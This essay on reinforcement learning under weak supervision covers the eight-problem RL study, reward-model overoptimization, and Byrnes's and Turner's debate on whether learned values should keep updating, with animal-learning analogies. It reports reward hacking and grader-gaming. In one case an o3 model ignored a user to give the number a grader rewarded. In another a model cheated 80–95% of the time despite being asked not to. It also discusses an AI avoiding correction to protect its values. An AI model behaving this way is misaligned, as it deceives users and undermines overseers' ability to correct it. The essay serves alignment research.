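
### Eight maths problems

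These students learned from labels on examples that somebody else had chosen, whereas in reinforcement learning a policy learns from scores on its own answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) weakened the supervision in three ways. They gave the models very few problems, marked many answers incorrectly, or replaced the answer key with a signal from the model itself. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, working on maths, science and graph puzzles.

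A Qwen model specialised in mathematics, trained on only eight maths problems, kept improving for about 300 steps and gained 30 percentage points on a standard test. A Llama model learned the same eight problems faster, reaching its highest training score after 55 steps, but gained only 11 points on the test.

To create wrong marks, the researchers replaced the correct answer in the key with the wrong answer the model gave most often. Qwen still improved at maths and science when 70% of the answers in the key were wrong. Llama got worse once half were wrong, and so did Qwen on the graph puzzles. Llama's training score in maths rose almost equally fast however many answers were wrong, so it was apparently memorising the answers in the key, right or wrong.

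Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so it did not lack ideas to try. But according to another AI model used as a judge, Llama's reasoning in maths often did not support its final answer, even when that answer was correct. Rewarding a correct answer in these cases strengthens reasoning that had little to do with it.

The researchers then tried to give a Llama model what it lacked by continuing its pretraining on 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text and showing it worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. After this preparation, it improved under all three kinds of weak supervision. Showing it only the final solutions to the same problems instead mostly failed, even after the extra pretraining. Rahman and colleagues conclude that success is "largely determined before RL begins".

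Their choice of problems supports this reading. They kept only those that a model had solved in at least one of 16 attempts but not all 16, so training never required a solution that the model could not already find. Whether the same holds for much larger models or much longer training remains to be tested.

### Wrong answers a policy can exploit

The third kind of weak supervision had the worst results. One version rewarded models for being certain of their answers, and every model's performance eventually collapsed. Another rewarded the answer a model gave most often over several attempts. This helped only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics. A general Qwen model improved at science at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on giving the same answer every time.

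Mistakes do more harm when they share a pattern that the learner can pick up, as they did in the sarcastic reviews. This is why a policy could cope with a key that was 70% wrong but not with its own majority vote. Each wrong entry in the key rewards one wrong answer to one problem, and the policy has to discover each of those answers separately. With a majority vote, the policy can raise its score on every problem at once by always giving the same answer.

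A policy can also go looking for such mistakes. Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to a bad answer once in every 1,000 answers. If the reward model only labels a fixed set of answers, 0.1% of the labels are wrong, and a student will probably ignore them. If a policy writes *n* answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one of the *n* is overrated is

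1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a model gives a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 tries on average, the chance of getting at least one is 1.6% in 16 answers, 63% in 1,000 and over 99% in 5,000. Reinforcement learning then makes that kind of answer more common in the next batch.

So a reward model that learns well from weak labels might still fail when a policy is optimized against it. Burns and colleagues raised this question in 2023 but didn't test it. Le and colleagues ran a limited test in which their reward models picked the best of four replies from UltraFeedback. Anchored models chose correctly about 2 percentage points more often than models with simple training, but choosing among four replies is a very small search, and they left reinforcement learning to later work. In the experiments on overoptimization, larger reward models were harder to exploit, which is mildly encouraging for a strong student,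 but those models had learned directly from the gold model's labels rather than from a weaker supervisor's.

### Genome and reward model

An inborn evaluator and a reward model both train a learner whose concepts they did not supply. They differ in when the learner forms its concepts and in who can correct the evaluator.

| | Inborn evaluator | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the learner's concepts | the animal's own experience | mostly pretraining on human text |
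| When they form | after the genes have fixed the evaluator | before developers train the policy |
| What the evaluator responds to | simple signs, such as sweetness | complicated patterns in whole answers |
| Most harmful mistakes | those that share a pattern | those that share a pattern |
| Finding a concept inside the learner | impossible for genes to do in advance | possible afterwards, with correct examples |
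| Correcting the evaluator | natural selection, over generations | retraining, whenever developers choose |

The comparison holds best for where concepts come from. A chick's crude preference for hen-like shapes doesn't specify what its mother looks like, and an answer key for eight problems contains too little information to teach mathematics. Both signals can work because the learner does most of the learning itself. This also explains why the same eight problems would produce very different results in Llama and in Qwen.

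A student model can overcome scattered errors in its training signal, as the model that learned to recognise hands did, but consistent errors mislead it, much as the red box misleads a laboratory chick.

A language model has read about honesty, friendship and health before it receives any reward, whereas a baby has to form these concepts while sweetness, warmth and faces are already shaping what it does. The reward model's task is therefore easier, since it only has to pick out a concept the language model already has. This advantage may shrink for abilities that no person has, because nobody has written about them. Burns and colleagues made a start on this problem with images. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a stronger network that had learned from unlabeled pictures, and that network still did much better than AlexNet.

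Human text also teaches a model concepts that a developer might not want a reward to reinforce. Unlike a baby, which doesn't know that a taste circuit is scoring its food, a language model has read about examiners, users' ratings and how to impress people. Pleasing the rater is therefore available as a goal from the start, and it fits the rater's scores better than honesty does whenever the rater makes a mistake.

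Developers can also look inside the learner. Turner's argument that genes cannot locate a learned concept depends on the genes being fixed before the concept exists. A developer can wait until pretraining is over and then fit a linear probe to locate the concept. But the probe needs correct examples, which are scarce for the tasks on which people are weak supervisors.

A gull keeps the same inborn detectors for life, while developers can replace a reward model within days if they notice that something is wrong. Natural selection soon removed the evaluators that favoured carnivores in Ackley and Littman's simulation, but no such process removes a reward model that favours persuasive wrong answers. If the people who relabel the data also find those answers convincing, the new reward model will favour them too.

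## 2025 and 2026: whether learned values should keep updating on a crude signal

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes considers stopping a learner from learning from a faulty evaluator instead of replacing the evaluator. He imagines a future AI that, like a brain, is always learning in two ways. The first updates its world model, as when someone hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and knows more but wants the same things as before. The second updates its desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. The AI needs the first kind of learning to get anything important done, but a developer could limit the second kind or switch it off.

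In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes explains how an AI can go wrong whether or not it keeps updating its desires. If it keeps updating them, new circumstances will eventually make the signal differ from what the developer meant by it, and the AI will follow the signal. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody aims for it. If the AI stops updating its desires, its understanding of the world still changes, and the old desires gradually lose their original meaning.

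### Jelly, then botany

Suppose a learner's only reward signal is a sweetness detector, which gives strawberries, raspberries and blackberries a score of 1. By the end of its first year, the learner values anything it classes as a berry at about 1. One version of this learner keeps updating its values forever, with each taste moving its value for a food halfway to the detector's score. The other stops updating its values after the first year but keeps learning facts.

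In the second year, a calorie-free jelly appears, which the detector scores 3. After one taste, the first learner values the jelly at 1.5, more than any berry, and soon eats little else. The second learner may taste the jelly too, but it cannot learn to want more, so it keeps eating berries and stays healthy.

In the third year the jelly runs out, and both learners study botany. To a botanist, strawberries, raspberries and blackberries are not berries, but chillies and aubergines are. If the old value stays attached to the concept "berry", both learners now want chillies. The first learner tries some, finds that they aren't sweet and soon corrects itself, but the second never does.

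| Value after three tastes | Keeps updating | Stopped after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Jelly, year 2 | 2.63 | 0 |
| Chillies, year 3 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Strawberries, year 3 | 0.88 | 0 |

The second learner was also lucky with the jelly. If the jelly had arrived in the eleventh month, the learner would have strongly desired it for life, and would still have made the mistake about chillies. One reader of Byrnes's essay made a similar point, that "over" and "under" suggest a happy medium, when an AI can have both problems at once. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) also finds that what a learner ends up learning can depend on which strategies it happens to try first. Byrnes considers this dependence on early experience a smaller danger of stopping updates than changes in the learner's concepts.

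A person would not give up strawberries over a definition, because thinking about strawberries still makes them seem good. Byrnes thinks this makes the problem look easier than it is. When people ask whether some strange future would count as "human flourishing", they rely on their own inborn reactions, so the concept seems to extend to new cases very well. An AI that had only learned to value the concept would lack those reactions. It might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option, or replace the old concept with new ones it doesn't care about.

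### Refusing the drug

The first learner went wrong only because it tasted the jelly, and a learner with enough foresight might refuse to taste it. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes a learner without automatically becoming its goal. As in shard theory, reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, so someone who eats pizza with friends comes to want reward itself only if they were thinking about reward.

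Turner imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Later the robot works out what the button does. Pressing the button itself would train it to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish. It cares about clearing rubbish, so it leaves the button alone. Similarly, a person who foresees addiction can refuse cocaine and keep their values.

For this reason, Byrnes has never smoked. He calls the strategy "deliberate incomplete exploration" and points out that it can protect bad values from correction as well as good ones from corruption.

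Some mathematical results seem to rule this out. In a method called value iteration, the learner keeps a value for every possible situation and repeatedly passes it back to the situations that lead there. If cocaine on the far side of the world is rewarding enough, its value eventually reaches the learner's current situation, and the learner sets off to get it. Turner replies that such results assume a learner that explores everything, and that a real learner that tried every action would soon die. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* supports a narrower version of his point with a simulation in which a trait that no action displays can neither spread nor decline.

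However, the learner has to avoid the drug every time. If a person has a one-in-a-million chance each day of trying it by accident, the chance over 30 years is about 1%. If a policy has the same chance with each answer and writes ten million answers during training, it is almost certain to come across the equivalent of the drug. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, multiplying the variety of training by a fixed factor can offset each tenfold cut in the initial chance of reward-seeking.

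The tests on o3 also suggest that more training can turn a learner back toward the signal, since later checkpoints more often did what the grader rewarded. In one example that Højmark and colleagues picked out, a user asked for an odd number, but a block of data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model deliberately ignored the user and gave an even number. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a learner that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The model's choice here fits that description, but a single hand-picked case cannot show that it reliably chooses this way.

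Turner's argument is also narrower than its title suggests. In 2023 he added a note limiting it to methods that adjust a policy directly, without using a world model to plan. That leaves out people, who plan, and the kind of AI that Byrnes worries about. Turner also wrote that he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model, which already has a concept of reward that could be active when the first reward arrives. His lasting point is that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the word "reward" and needs its own explanation.

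### A standard fixed in youth

Some of an animal's values stay open to change, while others become fixed. A cue loses its appeal when food stops following it, but a chick can normally imprint for only a few days. A fear of spiders can persist for a different reason. In Byrnes's theory, expecting a fright can confirm the expectation, so the fear may survive thousands of harmless garden spiders unless carefully designed therapy corrects it.

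Songbirds combine a fixed standard, the memorised song of an older bird, with continued learning. According to *Correctness is its own reward*, a young male zebra finch practises without any outside reward.

The bird forms his memory of the adult's song early. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* (2024) reports that cutting one input to HVC, a brain area that controls song, disrupts learning from the adult if done beforehand, but not afterwards. Some HVC cells respond to the adult's song while the bird is young, and neighbouring cells suppress this response once he grows up.

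Practice depends on a signal that compares how well the bird sang each note with how well it expected to sing it. Kasdin, Duffy and Gadagkar (2025) summarise experiments in which researchers distorted what adult birds heard of their own singing. Certain dopamine neurons fired less after the distorted notes. An adult sings nearly the same song every time, so there is usually little for this signal to correct. But it remains useful. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* (2019) reports that Bengalese finches with less dopamine had trouble correcting errors that researchers introduced.

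The signal also changes when a male sings to a female. Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, recorded from these neurons as males went from singing alone to courting, and found that the error signals faded and the neurons began responding to the female's calls. *Male songbirds turn off their self-evaluation systems when they sing to females*, a summary of a talk on this work, suggests that noticing mistakes helps a bird practise but could distract him while he performs.

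This works well for song because the standard is a sound, which stays the same however much the bird learns. But a person's idea of honesty or friendship can change a great deal.

Byrnes thinks people pause some of their social learning too. They learn compassion from people who are physically present, and do not unlearn it when those people are absent. He imagines an all-powerful being that offers him a series of secret bargains. The first prevents 100,000 HIV infections at the cost of a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye, and he accepts. By the tenth day, the offer is a small bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for a planet of billions of happy aliens, and he refuses in horror.

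In 2025 he partly attributed this refusal to the pause in learning. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he partly retracts that explanation. He now thinks it matters more that the reward responds to his belief about whether the aliens are happy. Pausing updates by itself produces things like phobias rather than kindness.

### Options for AI designers

Early stopping has the clearest quantitative support, since it would have kept the gains in the overoptimization experiments and worked about as well as a KL penalty. But Gao and colleagues could tell when to stop only because they had a gold model, which a developer with a real task lacks.

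Byrnes also doubts that a learner picks up the intended goal first. He expects an AI to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because the first is closely tied to something the AI can observe, which is people getting annoyed. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong goal. Even if the goal were right, early stopping would not solve the problem of changing concepts. Freezing the world model as well would reduce that problem, but the AI could then learn nothing lasting about a changing world.

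Fresh human labels are better suited to changing concepts, because people can judge a new case by their own reactions. Gao and colleagues calculated that repeated retraining would help, but did not test it. The policy would still learn to repeat people's mistakes.

Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model given new labels might learn only what graders reward in particular settings, and keep its underlying aim. They cite a 2025 experiment in which safety training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Developers also can't count on telling a model what they want. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports a test in which a model cheated 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and asking the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended raised the rate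 to 95%.

Using several evaluators helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two reward models overrates one answer in 1,000, and a developer accepts an answer only if both score it highly. If their mistakes are independent, both will overrate one answer in a million, and a policy that writes 5,000 answers has a 0.5% chance of producing at least one that both overrate. If they share a fifth of their mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same people, both will overrate about one answer in 5,000, and the chance rises to 63%.

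OpenAI did not require this kind of agreement when it added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training. Adding evaluators can ease the first half of the dilemma, but the policy will still follow any mistake they all share. When concepts change, extra evaluators help only if at least one of them can judge the new cases.

The most ambitious option is an evaluator that improves along with the policy, much as Hibbard proposed in 2004. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey from the Fudan NLP Group, lists this approach as one of its three main structural remedies. In principle, it addresses both halves of the dilemma, since the evaluator can correct old mistakes and keep up with new concepts. But something has to keep the evaluator's judgments close to what people want. If it learns mainly from the policy's outputs, the two may converge on something else. Feedback can also amplify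 an accident. MIRI describes a case where a loop left several AI models fixated on creatures.

Byrnes describes a related dilemma about drift. If developers do not lock in any current values, such as opposition to torture, they cannot predict what an AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. But locking some in rules out moral progress, and the AI may break when the world changes.

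### Why Byrnes leans towards updating

Byrnes repeatedly rejected one plan because the AI would keep updating and the next because it would stop. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he concludes that he has to accept one of these risks, since people would face the same dilemmas even if advanced AI were impossible. He tentatively prefers continued updating, mainly because people already live that way. Their values change over decades as they learn, and they often consider the changes an improvement.

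This precedent is weaker for an AI much more powerful than the people around it. Byrnes himself raises the worry that people go astray without social contact or with unchecked power, though he mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, as someone who stayed fairly sane and humble.

His plan would also postpone part of the problem. The AI would think about how to protect the world from dangerous AI and discuss its ideas with people before anyone used it to transform the world, so its concepts would have less to adapt to at first. He admits that this is only a delay, because hard thinking about philosophy can overturn an AI's concepts even without new technology.

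Some readers think Byrnes underrates how well a model can extend values it has already learned. One pointed out that Anthropic's Claude models already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral questions, and that culture has corrected people's instincts as well as expressing them. For most of history, hardly anyone objected to slavery, although many people saw its victims every day. Byrnes agrees that today's language models are basically fine, mostly, he thinks, because they imitate human writing. He expects reinforcement learning to have more influence in future. He also thinks these moral questions are less new to the models than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

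He also expects that an AI with enough foresight will protect the values that matter to it, much as he protects his own by not smoking. But an AI that already wanted approval more than honesty could protect that preference in the same way.
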